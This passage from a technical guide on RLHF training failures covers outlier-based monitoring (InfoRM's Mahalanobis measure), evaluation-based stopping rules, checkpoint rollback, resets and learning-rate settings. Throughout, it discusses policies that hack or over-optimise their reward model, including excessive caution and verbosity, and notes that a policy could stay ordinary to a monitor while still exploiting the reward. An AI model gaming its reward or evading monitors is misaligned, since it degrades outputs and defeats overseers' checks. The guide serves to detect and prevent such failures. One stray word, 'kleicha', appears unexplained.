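InfoRM uses an encoder, which is a language model with an extra layer, to turn the prompt and reply into a list of numbers called the latent representation. A small neural network then computes the score from that list. During training, each number is drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and variance the encoder outputs. The training loss adds to the usual comparison loss a penalty that grows as these distributions move away from a standard normal. Keeping any detail of the reply in the list therefore increases the penalty, which encourages the model to keep only details that help predict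 people's choices.

The measure of outliers is the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP). Its calculation has four steps:

1. Use the encoder to compute representations of replies from the initial policy and the current policy.
2. Estimate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the initial policy's representations. For each current reply with representation s, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(s − μ).
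3. Convert D² to a p-value, which is the chance that a reply from the initial policy would be at least as far out. If the initial representations are normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the list has numbers.
4. Count the share of current replies with a p-value below a threshold such as 0.01. This share is the MOP.

Dividing by the covariance makes the distance depend on how much each number normally varies. For example, suppose the list has only two numbers, which are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5 among the initial replies. Suppose also that the reward score equals the first number, so the second has no effect on it.

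| Change from the average initial reply | Score shift, in standard deviations | D² | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First number up by 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Second number up by 2 | 0 | 16 | 0.0003 |
| First number up by 8 | 4 | 16 | 0.0003 |

The replies in the first two rows are equally unusual by straight-line distance. The Mahalanobis distance flags only the second, which a score monitor would miss because its score is exactly average. Both methods would flag the reply in the last row. InfoRM's real scoring network is more complicated, but it still reduces the whole list to one number.

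The researchers tested the measure on policies from four model families (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5), each with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then ran PPO on prompts from the same data. To decide which replies exploited the reward, they asked GPT-4 to look for known patterns, such as excessive caution, off-target answers, and wordy or repetitive text. The flagged replies were outliers for all four models on 15 datasets.

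The MOP stayed low early in training and later rose sharply. The researchers point out that the rise coincided with the appearance of outliers, but it had to, because the MOP counts outliers. GPT-4's labels and its comparisons of trained policies with the initial policy are better evidence. In those comparisons, policies trained against an ordinary reward model became markedly worse late in training.

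Those comparisons also show how a team could use the measure without changing its reward signal. The researchers trained some policies against ordinary reward models, then examined the policies' replies in InfoRM's latent space. The method doesn't work in an ordinary reward model's own latent space, so a team would need to train an InfoRM model alongside its existing one, but could reserve it for monitoring. The second model takes extra memory and computation but no new preference data.

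GPT-4's list of patterns concerns style and relevance, and a fluent reply with invented facts fits none of them, so the experiments can't show whether such replies would be outliers. If the encoder represents a confident falsehood the same way as a confident truth, the distance will miss the falsehood just as the score does, and the kleicha reply could go undetected by both.

The measure could also flag good replies, because it detects unusual representations whether or not the reply is good. In the experiments, the replies that GPT-4 labeled normal stayed close to the initial policy's replies. But a policy that learned a useful new skill might produce good replies that are far from the initial policy's, particularly if the initial model could hardly do the task.

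The expected baseline of 1% also needs checking. The researchers kept only the initial representations within a high-probability region, to bring them closer to a normal distribution. Removing outlying replies before estimating the covariance makes the estimated spread smaller, so more than 1% of ordinary initial replies might count as outliers. Engineers can measure the true baseline by calculating the MOP for a fresh set of the initial policy's replies.

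The researchers also use the distance as a training penalty, subtracting a multiple of it from the reward. Policies trained with this penalty had some of the lowest MOP values. This is weak evidence of safety, because training rewarded the policy for keeping that same distance low. A policy could in principle keep its representations ordinary while exploiting the reward in some other way, so runs trained with the penalty need a different monitoring signal.

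An earlier 2024 version of the InfoRM work used the Cluster Separation Index. It groups the policy's replies into clusters in the latent space, finds the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reply from the initial policy, and adds up these distances weighted by cluster size. A large value means many replies have moved together into a new region, as they might in pattern collapse. The index grows with the number of replies and the size of the representations, so it has no natural scale. The MOP is easier to interpret because it is always a share of replies.

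Similar methods can check prompts. Bai and colleagues used out-of-distribution detection, which identifies inputs unlike the training data, to reject most strange or harmful requests. The method needed few or no examples of harmful requests. Adding it to a monitor could help determine whether a shift in scores began with unfamiliar prompts or with a change in the policy.

### Evaluations that don't depend on the reward model

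Measures based on a reward model can share its mistakes. An outside evaluation, such as a benchmark or human comparisons, tests the policy more directly.

*EvalStop* uses outside evaluations to stop failing runs automatically. If the evaluation score falls twice in a row, its rule ends the run, frees the GPUs and keeps the best checkpoint. The paper tests this rule in a simulation of a shared computing platform with 64 GPUs and 200 jobs, 80% of which are RLHF runs. Some of those runs exploit their reward and others are healthy, and the stopping rules have no access to the labels.

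| Stopping rule | Correct alarms | Failing runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop when 65% complete | 57.1% | 100% | 64.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 57.0% | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Stop after two falls in the evaluation score | 98.3% | 99.3% | 1.5% |

In the simulation, the training loss can't distinguish healthy runs from failing ones because it levels off at about the same point in both. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' experience that a smoothly converging loss means little.

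The simulation provides no evidence about how well score monitoring works. It doesn't include a reward model, and the paper calculates the reward score directly from the training loss, so the score must rise whenever the loss falls and has no distribution over replies. None of the tested rules used the score.

The simulated curves also give the winning rule an advantage. In failing runs, the evaluation score peaks when the run is 55% to 75% complete and then falls by 0.1 to 0.3, while in healthy runs it keeps rising apart from noise. The simulation therefore defines failure as a decline in the underlying evaluation score, which is the change the rule looks for, so the experiment mainly tests whether the rule can detect that decline through the noise.

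The rule can tell failing runs from healthy ones when the evaluation score has little noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, the rule made no mistakes. At 0.05, it caught 88.9% of failing runs and stopped 7.2% of healthy ones. At 0.12, it caught 69.6% and stopped 14.0%. The paper treats values up to 0.05 as realistic for language model benchmarks.

A real run may be harder because its evaluation score can level off without declining. On a plateau with independent noise, three consecutive evaluations have a one in six chance of each scoring lower than the last, however small the noise is. The chance of at least one such false alarm is 29% over four evaluations and 52% over six. Counting only falls larger than the evaluation's normal noise would prevent many of these alarms.

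The rule can also act late. With evaluations every 15% of training, a run that peaks at 65% has only two scheduled evaluations left, at 75% and 90%, that could show a decline. In the paper, requiring three consecutive falls reduced the number of stopped jobs from 93 to 57, and requiring four reduced it to 2. Even with two falls, the alarm tends to come when a run is nearly finished, and the rule saved only 9.9% of the planned GPU time. Evaluating every 5% of training raised the saving to 24.1%.

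Only 20% of the RLHF runs failed, and 89.1% of the rule's alarms were correct. If 5% failed and the rule kept the error rates in the table, about 78% of its alarms would be correct. The rule would still be a good alarm, but those error rates come from curves that suit it.

Choosing the evaluation is also difficult. Zheng and colleagues tested their Chinese policy on C-Eval, a set of about 13,000 multiple-choice questions on 52 subjects, and it scored lower after PPO. People still preferred its replies to the fine-tuned model's, so a stopping rule based on C-Eval might have ended a run that was achieving its main purpose. But the lost knowledge mattered too, and neither the reward score nor the length of the replies would have shown it directly.

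Bai and colleagues found that RLHF made their smaller policies worse on a wide variety of language benchmarks, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters improved when tested without examples in the prompt. A falling benchmark result in a small model therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the policy is exploiting the reward model. It is better to evaluate the behaviour that RLHF is meant to improve separately from the abilities that it should preserve, and to interpret the two sets of results differently.

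An average over an evaluation can also hide rare but serious failures. Suppose the share of replies with dangerous advice rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Even if every dangerous reply counts as a failure, a benchmark's accuracy falls by only 0.9 percentage points. With 500 questions and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 1.8 points, so the drop would be hard to distinguish from sampling error. The mean reward score might barely move either. Counting dangerous replies directly works much better, because 2,000 replies would contain about 20 of them, up from 2. This requires prompts likely to provoke such replies and a reliable way to recognise them.

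### The missing error rates

No published study appears to measure how often score monitoring misses failing runs or raises false alarms. Neither the histograms from collapsed runs nor Bai and colleagues' over-cautious policy can provide an error rate, because in each case the researchers already knew that something had gone wrong.

A proper test would fix the statistics and thresholds in advance, apply them to many runs, and compare the alarms with people's judgements of the replies. The runs would need to include healthy ones whose scores rose a lot, since these are the most likely to cause false alarms. The test should also record when each alarm went off, because an alarm is of little use once people can already see the damage.

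Old training runs could supply some of this evidence without new training. *EvalStop* identifies replaying its rule on public training records as the main validation still missing. The same approach would work for score monitoring if the records included reference scores from the same reward model and raw scores for individual replies, not just an average reward curve.

Estimating the false-alarm rate takes many healthy runs. If the true rate is 5%, estimating it to within about three percentage points takes roughly 200 runs. Twenty healthy runs with no false alarms would still be compatible with a rate as high as 14%.

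## Going back to an earlier checkpoint

After a run fails, engineers can resume training from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the training state) made before the failure. This undoes the damage to the policy's weights but doesn't remove the cause, so the run may fail again in the same way unless something else changes.

### What to save

The policy's weights are enough to generate replies, but resuming training takes more.

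| Saved item | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- |
| Critic | A new critic predicts badly at first, so early updates are noisy |
| Optimiser state | The first steps are several times larger than usual |
| Running mean and standard deviation of the scores | Every reply looks unusually good or bad until the statistics catch up |
| KL coefficient, if training adjusts it | The penalty jumps back to its starting strength |
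| Step number | The learning-rate schedule starts again from the beginning |
| Position in the prompt data, and random seeds | Nobody can check whether the failure recurs on the same prompts |

The reward model and reference model usually stay frozen, so the log only has to record which versions the run used.

The optimiser state is easy to overlook when going back to a checkpoint. Most runs use Adam, which keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Each step is the learning rate times the first average, divided by the square root of the second. When gradients are mostly noise, positive and negative values partly cancel in the first average, and with Adam's default settings a typical step is about 0.23 times the learning rate. If the averages restart at zero, the first step uses a single gradient, so nothing cancels and every weight moves by the full learning rate,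 more than four times as far as in a typical step.

If training normalises scores with running statistics, the checkpoint needs to include them. Suppose scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and a restart sets the running mean back to 0. A typical normalised score jumps from 0 to 4, and the critic's predictions are then far too low. Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, report that PPO often diverged suddenly when they normalised scores with running statistics. Training was much more stable when they instead normalised the advantages within each batch, a method that has no running statistics to save.

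A full checkpoint commonly takes 14 bytes per parameter: two for the working copy, four for a more precise copy and eight for Adam's averages. That makes 98 gigabytes for a seven-billion-parameter policy, and as much again for a critic of the same size. The policy's working weights alone take 14 gigabytes, so a team can save those at every iteration and the full state less often. The team can't resume a run exactly from the working weights, but it can use them to help find when the failure began.

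### Finding where the failure began

The mean reward is a poor guide to when a collapse began, because other measurements, such as the critic's loss, can change first. Entropy, which measures how varied the policy's token choices are, can also fall early. Verma describes runs that are stable for about 80 steps and then collapse suddenly, with entropy falling while the learning rate stays at its peak. The last checkpoint before such a collapse may have a normal reward but low entropy, and a run restarted from it could soon collapse again.

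One run in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that signs of instability can appear many steps apart. Training went in rounds, each starting from the policy the previous round produced. In the fifth round, entropy had crashed by step 4. At step 20, a single very large update pushed the policy far from its reference. From step 21 to 70, the four replies to each prompt were nearly identical, so the advantages were zero and the policy stopped learning.

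Going back to step 20 of that round, based on the gradient alone, or to its start, based on entropy, would be too late. The policy's scores on outside tests had already collapsed in the fourth round, and a warning statistic that the paper calls polarisation had jumped from 0.054 to 0.195 in the third. The second round probably produced the last sound policy.

If the damage persists once it begins, engineers can use binary search to find when it started. They load the middle checkpoint, generate replies to the monitoring prompts and read them. If the replies are broken, the failure began earlier; otherwise, it began later. They then repeat the test on the half where it began. With 64 checkpoints, this takes six readings.

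Going back somewhat further than the first visible sign of instability is sensible. Each extra iteration adds only the time needed to repeat it, but restarting from a policy that is already damaged can waste the whole attempt.

### Lin and colleagues' restart

Lin and colleagues saved their model after every PPO iteration, trained until it collapsed, and went back to the version from three iterations earlier. They replaced the critic with a new one and trained it alone for one iteration before updating the policy again. The restarted policy reached a much higher reward, but training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations.

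Since the restart discarded three iterations, the second run got 7 to 17 iterations further than the first. The extra training alone could explain much of the higher reward, because a policy that trains longer before collapsing has more time to raise its score. Lin and colleagues don't compare this restart with one that kept the old critic, so the benefit of replacing the critic is unclear. Some of the higher reward could also come from over-optimisation.

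One iteration may have been too short for the new critic. Zheng and colleagues trained theirs alone until its loss was close to zero. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) studies policies that write long chains of reasoning, whose replies became much shorter during PPO. The shortening disappeared when the researchers first trained the critic to match the initial policy. They argue that this matching becomes more important as the initial policy gets stronger. That would apply to a policy restored from the middle of a run, which has usually improved on the fine-tuned model. Engineers can hold the policy fixed until the critic's loss on fresh replies levels off, rather than for a set number of iterations.

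Lin and colleagues borrowed the restart method from the developers of PaLM, a Google language model, who went back to an earlier checkpoint whenever the loss spiked during pretraining. The method is less reliable in RLHF. Pretraining text exists before the run starts, so engineers can go back and skip the batches around the spike. In RLHF, the policy generates its own training data. Engineers can still skip a batch of prompts, but if the policy is already slightly damaged, its replies to the next batch will be damaged too.

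The evidence of recovery is also weaker in RLHF than in pretraining. A return to the normal pretraining loss is a good sign because the loss measures how well the model predicts real text, whereas the reward score may return to normal because the policy is exploiting the reward model. RLHF also has a critic that can fail separately from the language model.

### Why over-optimisation is harder to undo

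After a training collapse, the reward score helps separate sound checkpoints from broken ones. If the run was otherwise healthy, a checkpoint from well before the drop will give usable replies, and a poor choice means little more than repeating some training.

After over-optimisation, the checkpoint with the highest reward score may be one of the worst. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, the reward used in training rose from 0.24 to 0.66 by the fourth round while the outside scores collapsed. Anyone choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward would have picked the damaged policy.

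Over-optimisation and collapse can also occur in the same run. If a policy over-optimises for 200 steps and then collapses, going back to the checkpoint with the highest reward score before the drop restores a policy that writes fluent replies but exploits the reward model.

The choice of checkpoint doesn't have to be precise, because Gao and colleagues' quality curve for reinforcement learning is very flat near its peak. Going back too far therefore loses little quality, as long as the policy had already made most of its progress by that checkpoint.

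After a return to an earlier checkpoint, the reward model still gives high scores to the tricks the policy had learned, so a policy that resumes training against it will probably learn them again. If the reward model stays the same, the restored checkpoint may be more useful as the final model than as a starting point for more training.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) tested rewards based on the model's own confidence, or on agreement among its answers, with no human labels. Training eventually collapsed however the researchers tuned it. One reward was the probability the model assigned to its whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has probability 0.9, a 10-token answer gets a reward of 0.35 and a 50-token answer gets 0.005. The policy learned to write answers that were too short, and restoring an earlier checkpoint would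 leave that incentive in place.

### Choosing a checkpoint by outside evaluation

After over-optimisation, the choice of checkpoint should depend on a measurement the policy wasn't trained to raise. While Kutalev and Markoff trained a seven-billion-parameter model with PPO, they tested it on several benchmarks, including GSM8K (mathematical word problems), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (knowledge of many subjects). They stopped training if any result began to worsen.

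They stop training because, once the reward score stops rising, normalising the advantages mostly amplifies noise, even though it had earlier made training stable. The gradient stays as large as before but its direction becomes chaotic, and the policy slowly deteriorates.

The final model's benchmark results fell only slightly or not at all, but in side-by-side comparisons with the fine-tuned model, it did better on some types of task and worse on others. Kutalev and Markoff suspect that the reward model was the cause, because they had trained it on replies from other models. When they tested it on pairs of the fine-tuned model's own summaries in which people had preferred the shorter one, it agreed with people only 34% of the time. The benchmarks were therefore useful for preserving general abilities but didn't show a decline in the replies that RLHF was supposed to improve. Side-by-side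 comparisons of a few candidate checkpoints, split by type of task, would have revealed that decline.

A rule that reacts to any decline also needs a margin for noise. If a team tests an unchanged model twice on five benchmarks with independent random error, there is a 97% chance that at least one score will be lower the second time. Requiring two falls in a row, as *EvalStop* does, reduces false alarms, and so does ignoring falls smaller than a benchmark's usual variation.

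Stopping training as soon as a benchmark score falls would end some runs almost immediately. Lin and colleagues trained a model by repeatedly generating 32 replies to each prompt and fine-tuning on the best one. As the model's reward rose, its translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while its common-sense reasoning first improved and then declined. No checkpoint was best on everything, so a team in this position has to decide how much lost ability it will accept.

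Lin and colleagues also tested a way of going only part of the way back. They averaged the weights of the models from before and after RLHF:

averaged weights = (1 − α) × weights before + α × weights after

Setting α to 0 gives the initial model, and 1 gives the trained one. For a given reward, these averages kept more of the old abilities than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early. Trying several values of α requires no further training, so it is worth doing before repeating part of a run.

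The evaluation should test what the current policy does. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) makes this point with world models, which learn to simulate an environment so that an agent can plan in it. The models' error on held-out data kept falling while the agents' performance collapsed. In one set of runs, the agent that performed best by far had the highest error late in training. In RLHF, a test on old replies could mislead in the same way, because the policy no longer writes replies like those.

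The best result among many checkpoints is partly due to luck. If ten checkpoints are equally good and their test results have independent errors with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points, the highest result will be about 2.8 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new questions gives a fairer estimate.

### Elastic Reset

Some methods go back on a schedule, without waiting for a failure. Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset*, keep a moving average of the policy's weights during training. After each update, they compute

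average ← (1 − η) × policy + η × average

where η is close to 1, such as 0.995. Every n steps, they replace the policy with this average and then set the average back to the initial model. Training continues with the same critic.

Lin and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the policy's recent weights and replacing the critic. Both choices make sense, because after a collapse the critic may have learned from broken replies, whereas a planned reset can happen while it is still sound. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that the critic improved over successive resets.

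The first test of the method was a translation game in which one model translates French into English and a second translates that English into German. Training rewards only the German, so the English can drift away from normal language. Both translations were scored with BLEU, which measures how much a translation overlaps with a human one.

| Training method | German (the rewarded task) | English (a measure of drift) |
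| --- | --- | --- |
| English model frozen | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.2 | 29.6 |
| With a KL penalty | 33.2 | 30.8 |
| With Elastic Reset | 32.9 | 36.3 |

Elastic Reset kept most of the gain in German without the loss in English. The German score fell slightly after the first reset and recovered within 5,000 steps, in a run of 50,000. A monitor has to allow for these planned drops so that it doesn't flag each reset as a collapse.

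The test closest to ordinary RLHF trained the language model LLaMA-7B to answer technical questions from Stack Exchange. PPO raised the average reward by 0.81 but lowered the share of HumanEval problems the model solved on its first try from 11.0% to 7.8%. Elastic Reset raised the reward by 0.96 and left the HumanEval result at 11.0%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gap between the methods is about five problems. The reward figures are averages over three reward models, which could share mistakes because they learned from the same kind of data. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that none of their tests measures human preference directly.

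They chose the reset interval by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting, and they warn that the method is sensitive to this choice. In a smaller experiment with 64,000 updates, they reset every 17 epochs out of 50, or roughly every 22,000 updates. With η at 0.995, a moving average that changed after every update would get half its weight from the last 138 updates, and the initial model would have no influence left by the first reset. But the results depended on whether the average was returned to the initial model at each reset, so they may have updated it less often. Anyone copying these settings would need to check how often the average was updated.

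### Reference Resets

Another kind of reset changes the reference model and leaves the policy as it is. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the reference model with a copy of the current policy at regular intervals. Each replacement drops the KL penalty to zero, and the penalty grows again as the policy moves away from its new reference.

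In theory, running several rounds, each with its KL penalty measured from the previous round's policy, is the same as running one round with a weaker penalty. If each round ends at the best policy under its penalty, it multiplies every reply's probability by exp(score/β), before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. After i rounds, the total factor is exp(i × score/β), which is what one round with coefficient β/i would give. Three rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore end at the same policy as one round at β = 0.1.

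In practice, when Ackermann and colleagues trained a model with one billion parameters, none of the fixed penalties they tried matched the resets. Their explanation is that reward hacking often corresponds to a sharp peak in the reward, where small changes to the policy would lower the score a lot. Late in each round, after the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank and the policy settled in a flatter region. The reward model was also more accurate on the policy's replies there, as judged by a larger "gold" reward model, so the next round began with a more reliable reward.

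The table gives the trained model's win rate against reference replies. The gold reward model judged the summaries, and GPT-4.1 Nano judged the replies to general instructions.

| Task and model | Fixed reference | Reference Resets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |
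| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.9% | 17.4% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 27.6% | 27.1% |
| Instructions, Qwen 2.5 3B | 52.8% | 49.2% |

Reference Resets helped a lot on summaries for three of the four models, but made little difference or did some harm on following instructions. For that task, Ackermann and colleagues got better results for all three models by dropping the KL penalty and penalising large gradients directly, with win rates of 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2%.

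Ackermann and colleagues advise training beyond the point where the reward levels off, but Kutalev and Markoff's policy deteriorated at that stage. The treatment of advantages probably explains the difference. Ackermann and colleagues used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the gradient can shrink when little is left to learn. Kutalev and Markoff normalised every batch, which kept the gradient large.

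Moving the reference also resets the logged KL divergence to zero, even though the policy is as far from the initial model as it was before. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* found KL divergence a poor stopping criterion for this reason, because each round measured only the distance from the previous round's policy. A run with resets should also log the divergence from the original model.

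### Checking whether the change fixed the run

Suppose a run collapses and engineers restart it from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate. If the restarted run stays stable, the lower learning rate may have fixed the problem, but the run might also have stayed stable at the original rate.

*Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* gives reason to take the second possibility seriously. Of eight runs with identical code but different random seeds, five collapsed. With another seed, training collapsed on an RTX 3080 graphics card but not on an RTX 5090, although the data and nominal settings were the same. The paper doesn't identify which difference in the training path was responsible.

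If an unchanged run has a three in eight chance of surviving, one successful restart is weak evidence that a new setting helped. Three successes in a row would happen about 5% of the time even if the setting had no effect. The three in eight figure comes from world models, so the rate for RLHF could be quite different, and a team usually doesn't know its own rate.

Other collapses are much more regular. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) studies a form of GRPO in which the policy trains on replies from an older version of itself. At each learning rate that led to collapse, three runs with different seeds all collapsed in the same batch. At two lower learning rates, all three runs passed the point where the paper's formula would have predicted a collapse without collapsing. When collapse is this predictable, avoiding it at a lower learning rate is good evidence that the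 change worked.

Engineers can test whether a collapse was systematic or due to chance by restarting the run from the same checkpoint with nothing changed. If the run collapses again at about the same step, the cause is probably systematic, and if changing a setting then prevents the collapse, the change probably contributed. If the unchanged run doesn't collapse again, the original failure was at least partly due to chance.

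A proper comparison needs several restarts with the change and several without it. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* (2026) uses a similar design to compare training methods. The researchers saved 23 good checkpoints of a PPO agent and caused collapses by randomly flipping the sign of its advantages. They ran every method from the same checkpoints, so none had an easier start. Few teams have the compute for 23 restarts of a large language model, but even two or three of each kind are more informative than a single recovery.

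The restarted run also has to continue for long enough to show whether the change worked. In the formula from *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, the number of steps before a collapse is inversely proportional to the learning rate. If a run collapsed after 200 steps, the same run at half the learning rate should last about 400. Running for 300 steps without a collapse would then not be evidence that the lower rate had fixed the instability.

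## Learning-rate schedules, reward scaling and the KL penalty

Restarting a failed run from a checkpoint helps only if something changes before training resumes. The easiest things to change are the training algorithm's settings, because changing them requires no new preference data or reward model.

| Setting | What it changes in the update | Failure it can address |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Learning rate | The size of every step | Training collapse from steps that are too large |
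| Critic pre-training | The accuracy of the first advantages | Erratic early training |
| Reward normalisation and clipping | How much of a batch's update a few extreme scores can determine | Early pattern collapse |
| Bounded reward or reward ceiling | The payoff for very high scores | Over-optimisation |
| KL penalty | The cost of moving away from the reference model | Over-optimisation and training collapse |

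The learning-rate schedule, reward scaling and KL penalty only affect how fast and how far the policy moves toward replies that the reward model may overrate. None of them makes the reward model's scores more accurate.

### What the learning rate controls

The learning rate scales every weight update. If an update is too large, it can invalidate the advantages in a batch, so lowering the rate is a sensible response to training collapse.

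A lower learning rate delays over-optimisation but does not prevent it. In the earlier example of a reward model that favoured length, quality peaked at 200 words and fell to zero at 400. If a policy reaches 400-word replies after 400 steps, halving the learning rate would delay that to about 800 steps. The slower run spends twice as many steps near the peak, so a monitor that checks every 50 steps has twice as many chances to detect the problem.

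Runs with different learning rates are hard to compare after the same number of steps. While the policy is still close to its starting point, halving the rate gives about half the score gain and a quarter of the KL divergence. The slower run may therefore look safer only because its policy has changed less. Comparing the two policies at the same KL divergence is fairer.

Lin and colleagues tested several settings for their three-billion-parameter model and found that a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the best balance between reward and stability when they trained all the weights. They used 10⁻⁵ with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, so a learning rate from a LoRA run is a poor guide for full training. They also suggest that LoRA may reach a higher reward than full training, because full training collapsed before it reached its best.

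Other published learning rates for PPO are similar to the one Lin and colleagues used for full training. Zheng and colleagues used 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the policy and 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ for the critic. The main experiments in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁶.

The right learning rate also depends on the batch size. Lin and colleagues found training unstable with batches of 128 and 2,048 replies, and settled on 512. Noise in a batch average shrinks with the square root of the batch size, so an average over 128 replies is twice as noisy as one over 512. Noise can't explain the instability at 2,048, and Lin and colleagues don't give a reason for it.

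### Warm-up, constant and decaying schedules

A schedule changes the learning rate during the run. Let η be the peak rate, m the final rate, W the number of warm-up steps and T the number of steps after warm-up. The usual formulas are:

warm-up: rate = η × t/W

constant: rate = η

linear decay: rate = η × (1 − t/T)

cosine decay: rate = m + ½(η − m)(1 + cos(πt/T))

Here t is the number of steps since the start of training in the warm-up formula, and since the end of warm-up in the others. The table gives the learning rate as a percentage of its peak.

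| Training completed after warm-up | Constant | Linear | Cosine to zero | Cosine to 15% of peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 25% | 100 | 75 | 85 | 88 |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 57.5 |
| 75% | 100 | 25 | 15 | 27 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Average | 100 | 50 | 50 | 57.5 |

Switching from a constant learning rate to a decaying one changes both the average rate and the shape of the schedule. If a run collapses at a constant rate and survives with a cosine schedule, a constant rate of about half the peak might have worked just as well.

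### Does decay prevent late collapse?

*Structure Over Scale* (2026) reports that a decaying learning-rate schedule prevented a late reward collapse in an eight-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO on mathematics problems with program-checked answers. At a constant learning rate, the reward peaked near step 200 and fell almost to zero by step 280. With all other settings unchanged, a cosine schedule that warmed up over the first tenth of training and decayed to 15% of the peak rate avoided the collapse. The paper attributes the collapse to large updates late in training, when the advantage estimates can become unstable, and also mentions the sparse rewards and the batch size of 64.

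The comparison includes only one constant-rate run and no control at a lower constant rate, so the cosine schedule's lower average learning rate could explain the whole difference. When the constant run collapsed, its learning rate summed over all steps equalled 280 steps at the peak rate. A cosine run would need to be about 490 steps long to reach the same total. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, halving the rate doubled the predicted number of steps before collapse, so a shorter cosine run might have ended too early to collapse.

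*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a short warm-up followed by a constant learning rate for reinforcement learning. Its best argument is that linear and cosine decay require knowing the total number of steps in advance, and engineers usually don't, because they stop an RLHF run when its win rate stops improving. If they plan for 1,000 steps and stop at 300, a cosine schedule that decays to zero will have lowered the learning rate only to 79% of its peak.

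The guide's other arguments are weaker. It suggests that rates near 10⁻⁶ are so low that further decay would leave the updates with no visible effect, but small updates add up over many steps if training keeps a high-precision copy of the weights. It also relies on a controller that adjusts the KL coefficient during PPO, but many runs use a fixed coefficient, and in any case a stronger penalty isn't the same as a smaller step.

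Warm-up–stable–decay, a schedule that the guide describes for pretraining, is a possible compromise. It keeps the learning rate constant for about 80% of the run and then lowers it quickly. In RLHF, engineers could keep the rate constant until the monitoring signals begin to worsen, then start the decay from a sound checkpoint. They would not have to choose the length of the run in advance.

Lowering the learning rate after a collapse has begun is less dependable. *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery* compared ordinary PPO with a version that used a fixed decay, starting from three of its saved checkpoints. The decay steadied training in some cases but needed manual tuning and behaved inconsistently across kinds of collapse. The paper reports more consistent results from its own method, which adjusts the rate in response to training. One collapse was so deep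 that the agent did not recover in the time available.

### Training the critic before the policy

Warm-up limits the damage from bad updates at the start of a run, when Adam's running averages and, in PPO, the critic's predictions are still unreliable. A linear warm-up over 100 steps moves the policy about as far as 50 steps at the full rate would, but the critic's errors still influence the direction of the updates.

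Zheng and colleagues found PPO more stable when they trained the critic alone first, and they recommend doing this instead of warm-up. They interpret the early fluctuations in ordinary PPO as a sign that training is mainly improving the critic and the policy has no consistent direction.

Their experiments support pre-training the critic more clearly than they support dropping warm-up. Their standard PPO setup included a warm-up over the first 10% of steps, and they don't report a direct comparison of the two methods. Pre-training the critic also doesn't affect the policy's Adam averages, which still start at zero. A short warm-up slows training only slightly, so a PPO run can reasonably use both. GRPO has no critic, so only the warm-up applies.

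Lin and colleagues found that changing the critic's learning rate did not clearly improve stability or the final reward. They had noticed that their training library multiplied the critic's loss by 0.1, and wondered whether the critic and the policy needed different rates. They tried a higher rate, a lower one, and rates that rose or fell every ten batches. The factor of 0.1 may not have mattered much, because Adam divides each gradient by its typical size, so scaling down a loss hardly changes the updates to weights that affect only that loss. The scaling does matter when the critic and the policy share weights.

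### Scaling, normalising and clipping the reward

Reward scaling divides each score by a running standard deviation. Zheng and colleagues found that PPO training went much the same with or without it. This is to be expected when training also normalises the advantages, because dividing every reward by the same number leaves the normalised advantages unchanged.

Scaling the reward scores doesn't scale the KL penalty. Suppose reply A scores 2 points more than reply B but has 10 nats more divergence. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, A leads by 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. If training first divides the scores by 4, the replies tie, since 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Dividing the scores by 4 changes the balance between reward and penalty exactly as multiplying β by 4 would, so engineers should choose β after settling the scaling.

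Normalisation with clipping goes further. Zheng and colleagues write it as

adjusted reward = clip((r − mean)/standard deviation, −δ, δ)

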